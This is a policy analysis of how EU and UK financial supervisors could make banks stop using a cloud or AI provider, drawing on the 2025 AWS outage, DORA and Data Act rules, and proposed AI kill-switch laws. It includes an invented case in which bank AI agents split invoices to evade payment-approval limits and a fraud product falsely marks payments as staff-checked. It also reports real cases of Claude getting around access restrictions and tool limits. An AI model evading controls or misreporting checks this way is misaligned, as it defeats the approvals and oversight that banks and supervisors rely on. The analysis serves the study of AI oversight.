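The outage began at 7:48 a.m. UK time in AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia and ended about 14 and a half hours later. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many companies and many of AWS's own services use. Software finds the database by looking up its address in a directory, which AWS updates automatically. One updating program ran late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another program then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the database with no address. The automatic system could not repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

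The database recovered in under three hours, but by then other services that relied on it had failed too.

| What failed in Northern Virginia | UK time, 20 October | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the database | 7:48 a.m. to 10:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min |
| Starting new servers, or connecting them to the network | 7:48 a.m. to 9:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min |
| Some of the systems that spread traffic across servers | 1:30 p.m. to 10:09 p.m. | 8 h 39 min |
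| Some customers' access to AWS's control panel | 7:51 a.m. to 9:25 a.m. | 1 h 34 min |
| Opening or viewing support cases | 7:48 a.m. to 10:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min |

A firm's options depended on what it had prepared. Servers that were already running stayed up, and firms that kept copies of their databases in other regions could use them, although updates to and from Virginia were slow. Firms that needed to start new servers in Virginia could not reliably do so until the evening.

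The outage also disabled tools that a firm might need to move elsewhere. Some customers could not sign in to the control panel, even for other regions. Some users of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the service check their details in Virginia. An exit plan that relies on the old provider's own tools could fail in the same way.

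### Which financial services stopped

In the UK, the outage hit three Lloyds Banking Group banks: Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. They restored their services after several hours, according to the IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*. The Independent reported that the outage-tracking site Downdetector had 6,925 reports about Lloyds at 9:31 a.m. Retail Banker International published an estimate that the problems at the three banks affected up to 25% of UK consumers. That probably reflects how many people use those banks, and far fewer are likely to have needed them that morning. The outage also affected the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the tax authority's website, according to Wiles's *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties*, and the money transfer firm Wise, according to RegTech Analyst's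 *UK finance warned on risks of major tech partners*.

AWS has had data centres in the UK since 2016, so it was not obvious why a fault in Virginia should stop a British bank. Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office* quotes Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who thought at least part of Lloyds's systems must have depended on Virginia. Lloyds might have designed them that way, or it might have bought another company's software that ran there. A bank that buys such software may not learn about the dependence until the service fails.

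The effect on EU financial firms is harder to establish. The outage began at 8:48 a.m. in Germany, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, so it covered the whole working day there. But the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) does not mention it, even though it explains the peaks in February, April and May. This suggests that the outage did not cause an unusual number of major incidents in the EU, but smaller disruptions would not appear in the figures.

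Neither the EU nor the UK had designated AWS at the time. Computer Weekly reported that the Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, wrote to the Treasury to ask why. Designation would not have brought the service back sooner, because AWS was already trying to restore it.

If banks were ordered to stop using AWS, it would still be working, unlike in this outage, so they could sign in, copy their data and ask for help. But the stop could also last much longer. In the outage, the Lloyds brands could tell customers to try again later. That advice wouldn't help customers during a suspension that lasts until a provider has fixed a serious risk.

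### A bank with a second bank in reserve

The UK app-based bank Monzo has prepared for the loss of its main cloud provider more thoroughly than most banks. It normally runs on AWS but keeps a separate backup, Monzo Stand-in, on Google Cloud. If the main system fails, customers can still pay by card, withdraw cash, make and receive bank transfers, check their balance and freeze a card.

Monzo's backup runs 18 software services, compared with more than 3,000 on the main system, according to AWS's *Monzo case study*. FStech's *Monzo customers hit by multi-hour outage* reports that the 18 use entirely different code, so a bug in the main system is less likely to affect the backup. Monzo took 10 months to build the backup and designed it to take over within seconds, according to LeadDev.

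Monzo had to use its backup banking platform on 19 August 2026, when technical problems disrupted its app and transfers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK's Digital Bank Monzo Rolls Out Backup Banking Platform Following Outage*. This was a serious test because the bank has about 15.2 million customers, although it needed the backup only briefly.

A bank with a similar backup could probably obey an order to leave its cloud provider within a day and keep basic payments going. It could not run normally for months on 18 services, so it would have to rebuild the rest elsewhere in the meantime. A bank without a backup could not build one in time. Monzo took ten months to build its backup, which is longer than the whole Article 42 process is likely to take in an ordinary case, and it was working with modern software it had written itself.

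### What the incident figures measure

DORA requires financial firms in the EU to report major technology incidents to their supervisors. An incident is major if it seriously harms systems that support critical or important functions. The firm sends a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. It then sends two further reports with more detail. The ESAs combined these reports for 2025, the first year of the reporting system.

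| Major incidents in 2025 | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Total | 3,383, or 0.18 per financial entity |
| Caused by a failure at a third party | 29%, or about 980 |
| Affected more than one country | 1,056 |
| Affected no clients or fewer than 1,000 | Almost 60% |
| Affected no transactions or fewer than 1,000 | 58% |
| Affected more than a million transactions | 30 incidents |

The third parties include technology suppliers, other financial firms and infrastructure companies. One failure can also be counted many times, because every affected firm files its own report. The total leaves out about 15% of notified incidents, because the ESAs had not received final reports on them by 5 February 2026.

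UK figures are similar. Firms attributed 27% of the incidents they reported to the FCA in 2025 to a third party, according to Francis and Dixon's *Strengthening resilience across an increasingly interconnected financial system*.

Most incidents did little harm, but this does not show that banks can manage without their suppliers. Firms usually ended an incident by quickly repairing the service they already had. Few would have had to replace a supplier, which an order could require.

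Two of the largest outages of 2025 show why a fallback for one part of a service may not be enough. When the euro area's main payment system failed for about 10 hours in February, its operators moved it to a second site, but some people still received their salaries and pensions late. During the power cut in Spain and Portugal in April, large banks kept their data centres running on generators, but many customers could not reach them because phone and internet networks had failed. Shops' card terminals also ran out of battery. A bank with a spare AI model could have a similar problem if both models depended on the same cloud company.

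### Reliance on a few AI suppliers

The ECB published two papers in November 2026 on the risks that banks share through their suppliers. One of them, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), drew on surveys and other research to examine how banks and asset managers use AI. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that these firms increasingly use AI to score borrowers, detect fraud and manage portfolios. They could be exposed to the same risks even if they use AI for different tasks, because they rely on a small group of model and cloud providers.

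*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026) found that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at a third party, and that a few large providers outside the EU handle much of the banks' outsourced technology, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). The ECB also sees an advantage in large providers, because they may have early access to the most advanced AI models and the skills to defend their customers with them. No cyber incident has yet spread through the whole euro area banking system.

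These findings make it likely that an order against one leading AI developer would affect many banks at once, but they do not show how many. The ECB paper calls for better data on the use of AI. It reports that about 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, but that figure covers companies of all kinds and does not show how many banks would struggle without a particular model.

A bank may also struggle to replace a model. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* quotes minutes from the Bank of England's AI Consortium, which includes UK financial leaders. The group found that concentration comes from the nature of the AI business. Alternatives can be scarce both for models and for the computing power to run them.

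### What an exit plan has to contain

Article 28 of DORA requires a financial entity to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must cover the provider's failure, a decline in the quality of the service and the end of the contract. The entity must be able to leave the provider without disrupting its business, breaking financial rules or giving its customers a worse service.

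The firm must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. It also needs contingency measures to keep its business running if the provider fails. After an urgent order, the firm would rely on these measures first, because even a well-planned move to another provider may take months.

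Article 28 of DORA does not specify how quickly a firm must be able to leave a provider. A bank could therefore have a well-tested plan for replacing an AI model over nine months and still be unable to stop using it within a week. DORA requires an exit strategy only for critical or important functions, so a bank may have no plan for a model it first used as an office assistant and gradually came to use for more important work.

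Supervisors publish little about how good these plans are. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies in cyber security and technology at 92% of banks, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. These figures are worrying, but a deficiency could be anything from weak passwords to a missing exit plan.

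EU supervisors probably know more about how ready banks are to lose a provider than they publish. Under DORA, each firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, in which it records whether it has an exit plan for a service and whether it has identified another provider. This information would help a supervisor decide which banks could obey an order quickly, though a firm can truthfully report having a plan that would not work. UK firms do not have to submit a register of important third-party arrangements until 18 March 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

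After the European Systemic Risk Board warned in July 2026 about cyberattacks using advanced AI, the ECB asked the heads of large euro area banks for action plans by the autumn. In its description of the request, the law firm Ropes & Gray advises financial firms to prioritize exit plans for important providers that the EU has not designated. These could easily include an AI developer.

### Changing provider under the Data Act

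The EU's Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, gives customers a right to switch between cloud services and limits how long the old provider can delay the switch. These rules have applied since 12 September 2025.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Customer's notice that it wants to switch | At most two months |
| Move to the new provider | At most 30 days |
| Move if 30 days is technically unfeasible | At most seven months |
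| Period for retrieving data after the move | At least 30 days |

An ordinary switch can therefore take about three months from the customer's notice, and a difficult one about nine. The customer may also extend the moving period once. The old provider must help the customer and keep the service running during the move, but the Data Act does not ensure that the new provider will be ready.

These periods are far longer than a UK order with immediate effect would allow. They are closer to the time an Article 42 order would take, and a bank could give notice when the formal warning came. If the warning came 60 days before the order, most of the notice period would be over when the order arrived.

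The Data Act does not stop a bank from obeying an urgent order. The bank can stop sending work to a service immediately, even if its contract runs for another two months and it still has to pay. But it may still need access to its data, so a supervisor should word the order to stop new work while letting the bank retrieve its records.

The Data Act probably covers many AI models that customers use through a cloud service, although it has exceptions for services built mainly for one customer. Even where it applies, it helps a bank less with a model than with a database. A bank that leaves a provider can take its documents, instructions and records, but probably not a closed model that the developer has adapted for it, because the developer would have to hand over its own technology.

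### Why a different model is not a direct replacement

A bank that moves a database to another company can check that every record arrived unchanged. It can't check a new AI model as easily, because two models can give different answers to the same question and both can seem reasonable.

The differences start with prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do. A bank's staff may have spent months adjusting a prompt until one model followed it reliably. Another model might ignore part of the same prompt or answer in a format that the bank's other software cannot read. Scores can also differ between models. Suppose a bank's staff check every payment with a fraud score above 80, which is 1% of payments with the old model. If the new model scores 3% of payments above 80, the staff will have three times as many to check, and the bank will not know at first whether it is catching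 more fraud or just annoying more customers.

If the bank had trained the old model further on its own examples, it would have to repeat that training on the new one. It would then need to test the result and get approval from the people responsible for risk, security and data protection. The bank can prepare much of this in advance, but a test from last year may be of little use if either developer has since updated its model.

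Some banks would also have trouble finding every use of the model. Software that a bank buys for customer service or contract checks may send text to an AI developer in the background, much as Lloyds may have depended on Virginia through another company's product. To obey an order fully, the bank would have to ask each supplier which models it uses. A supplier that sells to 50 banks would get the same urgent question from all of them, and might need time to replace the model in its own product.

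The simplest fallback is to have people do the work, but there may not be enough of them. Suppose a bank's model screens 500,000 payments a day and a person needs two minutes for each. Screening them all by hand would take about 2,400 people working seven hours a day. No bank would do that, so the bank would probably use simple rules to pick out the riskiest 1%, or 5,000 payments. If each of those took 10 minutes, the bank would need about 120 people who knew how to judge them, and it would miss some fraud that the model would have caught.

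Those skills can fade when people stop doing the work. The ECB paper cites figures from Anthropic's Claude.ai, where people handed over the whole task in 39% of task-related conversations in August 2025, up from 27% in January, as EconoTimes reports. These users were not mainly bank staff, but if banks follow the same pattern, fewer of their employees will have practised the work recently when a model has to stop.

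### When a model is easier to replace than a cloud platform

There is also a good case that banks could replace a model quickly. They usually send a model text and get text back, and many developers offer similar interfaces. Some banks have software that can send the same request to any of several models, so the technical change could take them minutes. Switching cloud platforms, by contrast, means rebuilding servers and copying huge amounts of data.

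Banks also get regular practice at changing models, because developers often retire old versions and banks then have to test their systems with new ones. A bank can use the same test cases on a competitor's model. The US agencies that blocked Claude in February 2026 did so on the day of the order, and one of Anthropic's partners soon moved a government contract to another model.

This argument is strongest for work that people check anyway. If a model summarises documents for staff, a slightly worse replacement is a nuisance, and the bank could switch the same day. But if a model approves payments or rejects loan applications on its own, the bank may not discover the replacement's mistakes until customers have lost money. A quick switch could still be safe if the bank had already run the replacement alongside the first model and compared their decisions.

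A bank that has done this could probably obey a fast order for most of its uses of AI. Keeping a second model ready costs money, but it should cost much less than a second bank, since most of the bank's other systems can stay as they are. Supervisors could reasonably ask for such a test where a model makes important decisions without a person checking them.

Even well-prepared banks could have trouble switching if they all did it in the same week. The remaining developers might not have enough computing power for the extra work, especially if an order also covered large companies outside finance. During AWS's recovery, so many servers tried to reconnect at once that the system managing them stopped making progress, and engineers had to limit new requests for hours. Supervisors could reduce this risk by asking the other developers about spare capacity before issuing the order, and by letting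 banks move their payment systems first.

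## Stopping a dangerous AI model that banks depend on, a worked example

How quickly supervisors could stop a dangerous model depends partly on how each bank gets it. The case below is invented, including its companies, numbers and dates, but the powers in it are real and are described as they stood in December 2026.

### A model that gets around payment controls

In the example, an American AI developer sells a model that 400 financial firms use. Neither the EU nor the UK has designated the developer. Two cloud companies, which both the EU and the UK have designated, run the model in their own data centres and sell it alongside their other services. An undesignated software company has built the model into a product that screens payments for fraud, and the product sends its requests straight to the developer's computers.

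| How the firms get the model | EU firms | UK firms |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | 120 | 40 |
| Through one of the two cloud companies | 130 | 40 |
| Inside the fraud-screening product | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | 100 |

Many of the firms use the model as an agent, which carries out a task in several steps and can operate other software. On Monday 1 March 2027, a bank reports to its supervisor that an agent told to pay a EUR 24,000 invoice split it into three payments of EUR 8,000. The bank requires a second member of staff to approve any payment above EUR 10,000, so none of the three needed approval. The agent had done the same with dozens of other invoices.

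Two more banks find similar records. At a fourth bank, the fraud-screening product had marked suspicious payments as checked by staff when nobody had looked at them. As far as the banks can tell, all the money went to genuine suppliers, but a forged invoice would have got through in the same way. The developer promises an update in six weeks and thinks banks can safely keep using the model until then.

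Real models have done milder things of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which its model Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool for fetching web pages, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

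These cases arose in Anthropic's own testing and internal use, and Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact. They make the invented case plausible, because a model that gets around a fee to finish a task might also get around an approval limit. But they are poor evidence of how often this would happen at a bank, where an agent can usually reach only the systems the bank has connected to it.

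Most firms would probably disconnect their agents from payments within hours, without waiting for an order. The European Union's *Art. 28 DORA* requires that a bank be able to end its contract if the provider has shown weaknesses in managing technology risk. Every contract must also oblige the provider to cooperate fully with the bank's supervisor, so the supervisor can get answers from a developer that nobody has designated. The powers to issue orders matter for the remaining firms, some of which may believe their own checks are good enough, no longer have the staff to do the work, or not know that their fraud-screening product contains the model.

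### While the developer is undesignated

The table shows the earliest date on which each power could take effect if the authorities acted as fast as the law allows.

| Power | Who receives the order | Is the condition met? | Earliest effect in 2027 | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK requirement on a firm | Each of the 100 UK firms | Yes | 1 March | The model at EU firms and outside finance |
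| UK direction | The two cloud companies | Yes | 1 March | The model at the other 60 UK firms, at EU firms and outside finance |
| EU banking law, for a bank under the ECB | Each bank | Probably, if its controls failed | 8 March, or sooner if the financial system is at risk | The model at insurers, payment firms and banks without an order |
| Article 50 of DORA | Each EU firm | Only if the firm has breached DORA | Within days, if national procedure allows | The model at firms that comply with DORA |
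| Article 93 of the AI Act | The developer | Uncertain | End of March, if the evaluation takes two weeks | The model outside the EU |
| UK prohibition notice | The cloud companies or their customers | Only if a cloud company breaks a rule | Mid-April | Depends on the notice |
| Article 42 of DORA | The 130 EU firms that use the cloud companies | Only after a recommendation and a warning to the firm | Mid-June | The model at the other 170 EU firms and outside finance |
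| Data protection law | The developer | Only if it mishandles personal data | Within days | The model in other countries |

The UK regulators could stop the dangerous use at all 100 UK firms on the first day. They could send 100 separate requirements, or they could direct the two cloud companies and send requirements only to the 60 firms that get the model another way, which would take 62 orders. Each order could forbid only using the model to start, approve or release payments, so staff could still use it to search documents.

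An EU response would vary more between firms. The ECB could act within about a week at the large banks it supervises, allowing them the minimum three working days to comment. A smaller bank, an insurer or a payment firm would depend on its national supervisor, which might have to find a breach before it could act. The supervisor would probably find one at the bank where an agent split invoices unnoticed for months, but might not at a bank whose staff caught the first split payment and blocked the rest.

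Article 93 of the AI Act contains the only power in the table that could stop the model at every EU firm with one order to the developer. To use it, the Commission would need evidence of a serious systemic risk. Agents that evade controls at hundreds of banks might qualify, but the developer could reply that nobody had lost any money. If the Commission decided that the problem was confined to banks, it would probably leave the case to their supervisors.

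The fraud-screening product is the hardest to deal with. A bank that stops using it loses a protection against fraud just when its other payment controls are in doubt. It would be better for the software company to replace the model in the product, but no financial supervisor can order that because the company has not been designated. Supervisors can only order banks to drop the product by a certain date and hope that this persuades the company to replace the model. The banks should at least know about the model if the product supports an important function, since DORA requires their contracts to state whether the supplier may subcontract that work.

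### Reaching the model through the cloud companies

To act through the cloud companies, the EU's Lead Overseer would first send each one a recommendation about this model only. DORA's subcontracting provisions would help little, because they cover new or planned arrangements, and the cloud companies in the example signed their contracts with the developer long ago. The provisions would matter only if a cloud company needed a new contract, for instance to host the developer's next model.

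The Lead Overseer has a better basis in its general task under European Union law, which is to assess how a critical provider manages the risk it may pose to financial firms. This includes the security and quality of its services. A model that a cloud company sells to banks is one of those services, even if another company trained it. The Lead Overseer could therefore recommend that the cloud company disconnect the model's agents from payment software, or have a person confirm each payment. If banks buy the model under the developer's own terms and the cloud company only supplies the computers, the cloud company could argue that the model is not its service, and the outcome might depend on contracts that few people have read.

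The Lead Overseer would also have to avoid affecting customers outside finance as far as possible. That should be manageable here, because a cloud company generally knows which accounts belong to banks and can change the settings for those accounts alone.

If a cloud company refused, competent authorities could eventually order its customers to stop using the model. Suppose the Lead Overseer sends a draft recommendation on 8 March and the company takes its full 30 days to comment. Under the more defensible readings of Article 42, the first order could come in mid-June. If the authority had to wait for both 60-day periods to end, the order could come in early August.

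Such an order would have a large gap because, according to the text on Springlex, it can only cover "a service provided by the critical ICT third-party service provider". A bank that had to suspend the model on its cloud platform could open an account with the developer the next day and keep using it. The bank's supervisor could prevent this with an ordinary order to the bank, but that would make the first order unnecessary.

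The recommendation would be more useful if the cloud company accepted it. A large cloud company has little reason to defend one feature of another company's model. It could switch that feature off for banks in a day, which would protect 130 EU firms without an order.

In the UK, regulators can direct the cloud companies immediately, but each regulator may act only for its own objectives. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Bank of England could act only to protect financial stability, which split invoices at 40 firms might not threaten. The FCA could more easily act to protect the integrity of the financial system, since the behaviour makes it easier to steal from banks. A cloud company would want the direction to identify such a threat expressly, because otherwise it would not be immune from claims by customers who lost the service.

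### If the authorities had already designated the developer

Now suppose the EU and the UK both designated the developer in 2026. The ordinary powers over firms remain available, and the AI Act and data protection law work as before, but three other powers change.

| Power | Who receives the order | Is the condition met? | Earliest effect in 2027 | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK direction | The developer | Yes | 1 March | The model at EU firms and outside finance, plus any cloud copies the developer cannot switch off |
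| UK prohibition notice | The developer, its financial customers or both | Only if the developer breaks a rule or disobeys a direction | Mid-April | The model at EU firms and outside finance |
| Article 42 of DORA | All 300 EU firms, from their own supervisors | Only after a recommendation and a warning to the firm | Mid-June | The model outside finance, and at firms whose supervisors do not act |

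Designation would help the UK more than the EU. One direction to the developer could replace the 62 orders, although the regulators would probably also direct the cloud companies in case the developer could not switch off those companies' copies.

The fraud-screening product would still be difficult, because it may send requests for UK and EU banks through the same account and the developer could not tell them apart. The developer would then have to cut off the whole product or rely on the software company to separate its customers. A UK order could therefore take fraud screening away from 50 EU firms whose supervisors had not decided anything. The UK regulators have good reason to call their European counterparts first, even if the call delays the direction by a few hours.

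In the EU, designation would extend Article 42 from 130 firms to all 300 but would not make it faster. Designation could also delay the use of ordinary powers if a bank insisted that its supervisor get the Lead Overseer's agreement first. The ECB could probably avoid that dispute by telling the bank only to restore its own approval limit.

In the EU, designating the developer after the evidence appears would come too late. If the notice and reply periods began on 1 March and ran in full, oversight would start around 9 June and the first Article 42 order could follow in mid-September, not counting the time needed to assess whether the developer was critical. In the UK, the Treasury's usual six-month designation process would end on 1 September. The Treasury could shorten it in an emergency, but the regulators could already have acted through the banks by then.

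### If the danger is to the public

In a second version of this example, the model stays within payment controls and works well at all 400 firms, but researchers find that it can guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon.

The financial powers no longer fit this case. Articles 42 and 50 of DORA, EU banking law and the UK powers exist to protect financial firms, their customers and the financial system, none of which this model directly threatens. Data protection law does not help either.

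The AI Act, by contrast, covers threats to public safety, so it fits this version better than the first. The Commission could ask the developer to withdraw the model from the whole EU market by about the end of March. The UK has no equivalent, but *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

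Even if the financial supervisors found a way to act, they would achieve very little. Suppose the developer has 40,000 business customers as well as millions of individual users. If all 400 financial firms left, it would lose 1% of its business customers, and the model would keep running for everyone else, including anyone trying to make a weapon. The banks would have to pay to switch, and the public would be no safer. In the first version, stopping banks from using the model removes the danger, because the model causes harm only when a bank lets it handle payments.

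### How the US stopped two models in one evening

The US government has already used an export law to have two AI models shut off worldwide. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

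The software developer Willison (2026) had a program send Fable a short message about once a minute that evening. The last reply came at 9:57 p.m., and the next attempt failed at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter. The error message contained an instruction to use an older Anthropic model.

The government let the models back in stages. It first allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test future models before release. DW reported that the company had also agreed to proactively look for and deal with security risks.

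TechRepublic reported in *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* that the UK and the EU lobbied for exemptions, and that the UK's request seemed likely to fail. A bank in London or Frankfurt could therefore lose an American model overnight through an order that its own supervisor did not make and could not delay. The models had been available for only days, so few firms can have depended on them yet. A similar order against a model that banks had used for two years would be much more disruptive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that export controls can also affect internal tools and agents that send requests to a controlled model.

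### Proposals for a dedicated power

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams had already described how a developer could respond if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. It could block certain users, limit how often they use the model, remove a feature, forbid some uses or shut the model down. They advised developers to keep control over access to their models and to agree with customers in advance that such steps were allowed. Their advice was mainly for developers acting voluntarily, while several proposals from 2026 would let a government give the order.

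In the US, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, it would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to maintain the technical means to cut off users, suspend risky uses and stop a model completely.

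A company that ignored an emergency order under the bill could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. For a developer earning $100 million a day, that is a fifth of its revenue. DORA's maximum daily penalty is 1% of daily turnover, and it does not apply when a company refuses to follow a recommendation.

In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with 11 co-sponsors from several parties. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would need equipment to carry out such an order and secure communication channels to receive it, and would have to hold regular exercises.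 The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June.

Neither version of the invented case fits Sobel's amendment well. The amendment applies only if an AI system has caused or contributed to a compromise of a relevant network or information system, and that compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A model that can help make a biological weapon may not have compromised any system yet. The payment agents have arguably compromised the banks' systems, but a few dozen split invoices are not catastrophic, and the Regulations that the Bill amends leave banks to the financial regulators. The American bill appears broad enough to cover both versions, because its test is whether the government considers the model too dangerous.

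Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* lists four areas Amodei wanted assessors to test: biological weapons, cybersecurity, control over AI systems, and the automation of research and development.

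### Arguments for and against an emergency power

The main argument for a dedicated emergency power is that the existing powers were made for other purposes. Financial supervisors can protect banks but not the public, and the Commission can act only in the EU and only after an evaluation. A dedicated power could cover any serious danger and bind the developer and the cloud companies at the same time. It would also replace the dozens or hundreds of separate orders in the first version of the example. Each of those orders takes staff time, and any firm that a supervisor overlooks keeps using the model.

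Critics can point out that governments will sometimes stop a safe model. Anthropic and the government still disagreed about the facts behind the June order when Anthropic cut off its users. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House adviser David Sacks described a way around Fable's safeguards that could help produce a working cyberweapon. Anthropic thought the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could find. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost the models for 19 days with almost no benefit.

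A law can limit the harm from such mistakes but not prevent them. It could make an order expire after two weeks unless the government produced better evidence, and let a court cancel it sooner. Sobel's amendment would let the High Court award compensation after some emergency interventions. That would make ministers more careful, perhaps too careful if compensation for stopping a widely used model could run into billions.

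A halt could also do more damage than the model, particularly if hundreds of banks relied on it to screen payments. This is a strong objection to a power that can only switch a model off, but a much weaker one if the government can order a partial stop, like those in *Deployment Corrections*. In the invented case, disconnecting the agents from payments would remove nearly all the danger and leave the document searches running. The banks would still need people or another system to process the payments, so the government should consult the financial supervisors first, even if only for an hour.

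Political misuse is harder to guard against. The June order came while Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Bove noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which made the risk of another shutdown especially costly. A government with this power might win concessions unrelated to safety just by threatening to use it.

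Rozenshtein replies that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process for doing so. The June order suggests that developers can face political pressure even without a dedicated law. Amodei likewise wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A report to Parliament within a week would help, but it would come after the halt, and a government with a large majority might have little to fear from the debate. It would be better to require an independent technical body to confirm the danger before the order or within a few days of it, so that a minister alone could not keep a model offline.

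The body would have to work with weak evidence at first. On 1 March 2027, the supervisors in the example have records from four banks, and the developer disagrees with them. They do not know how often the agents evade controls, whether the cause is the model or the banks' instructions, or whether a competing model would do the same. A proper assessment could take weeks. Amodei's proposal relies on outside assessment, so it suits decisions about releasing a model better than decisions about one already moving money.

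The authorities could answer this objection by matching the order to the evidence. Four banks' records are enough to justify having a person approve every payment for two weeks, since a mistaken order would take up little more than staff time, but not to justify withdrawing the model from every customer. In that time, the developer could search its own records for the same behaviour, and an independent team could test how often the agents split invoices. If the agents split them often, the authorities could extend the order until the developer had released its update and the team had tested it.
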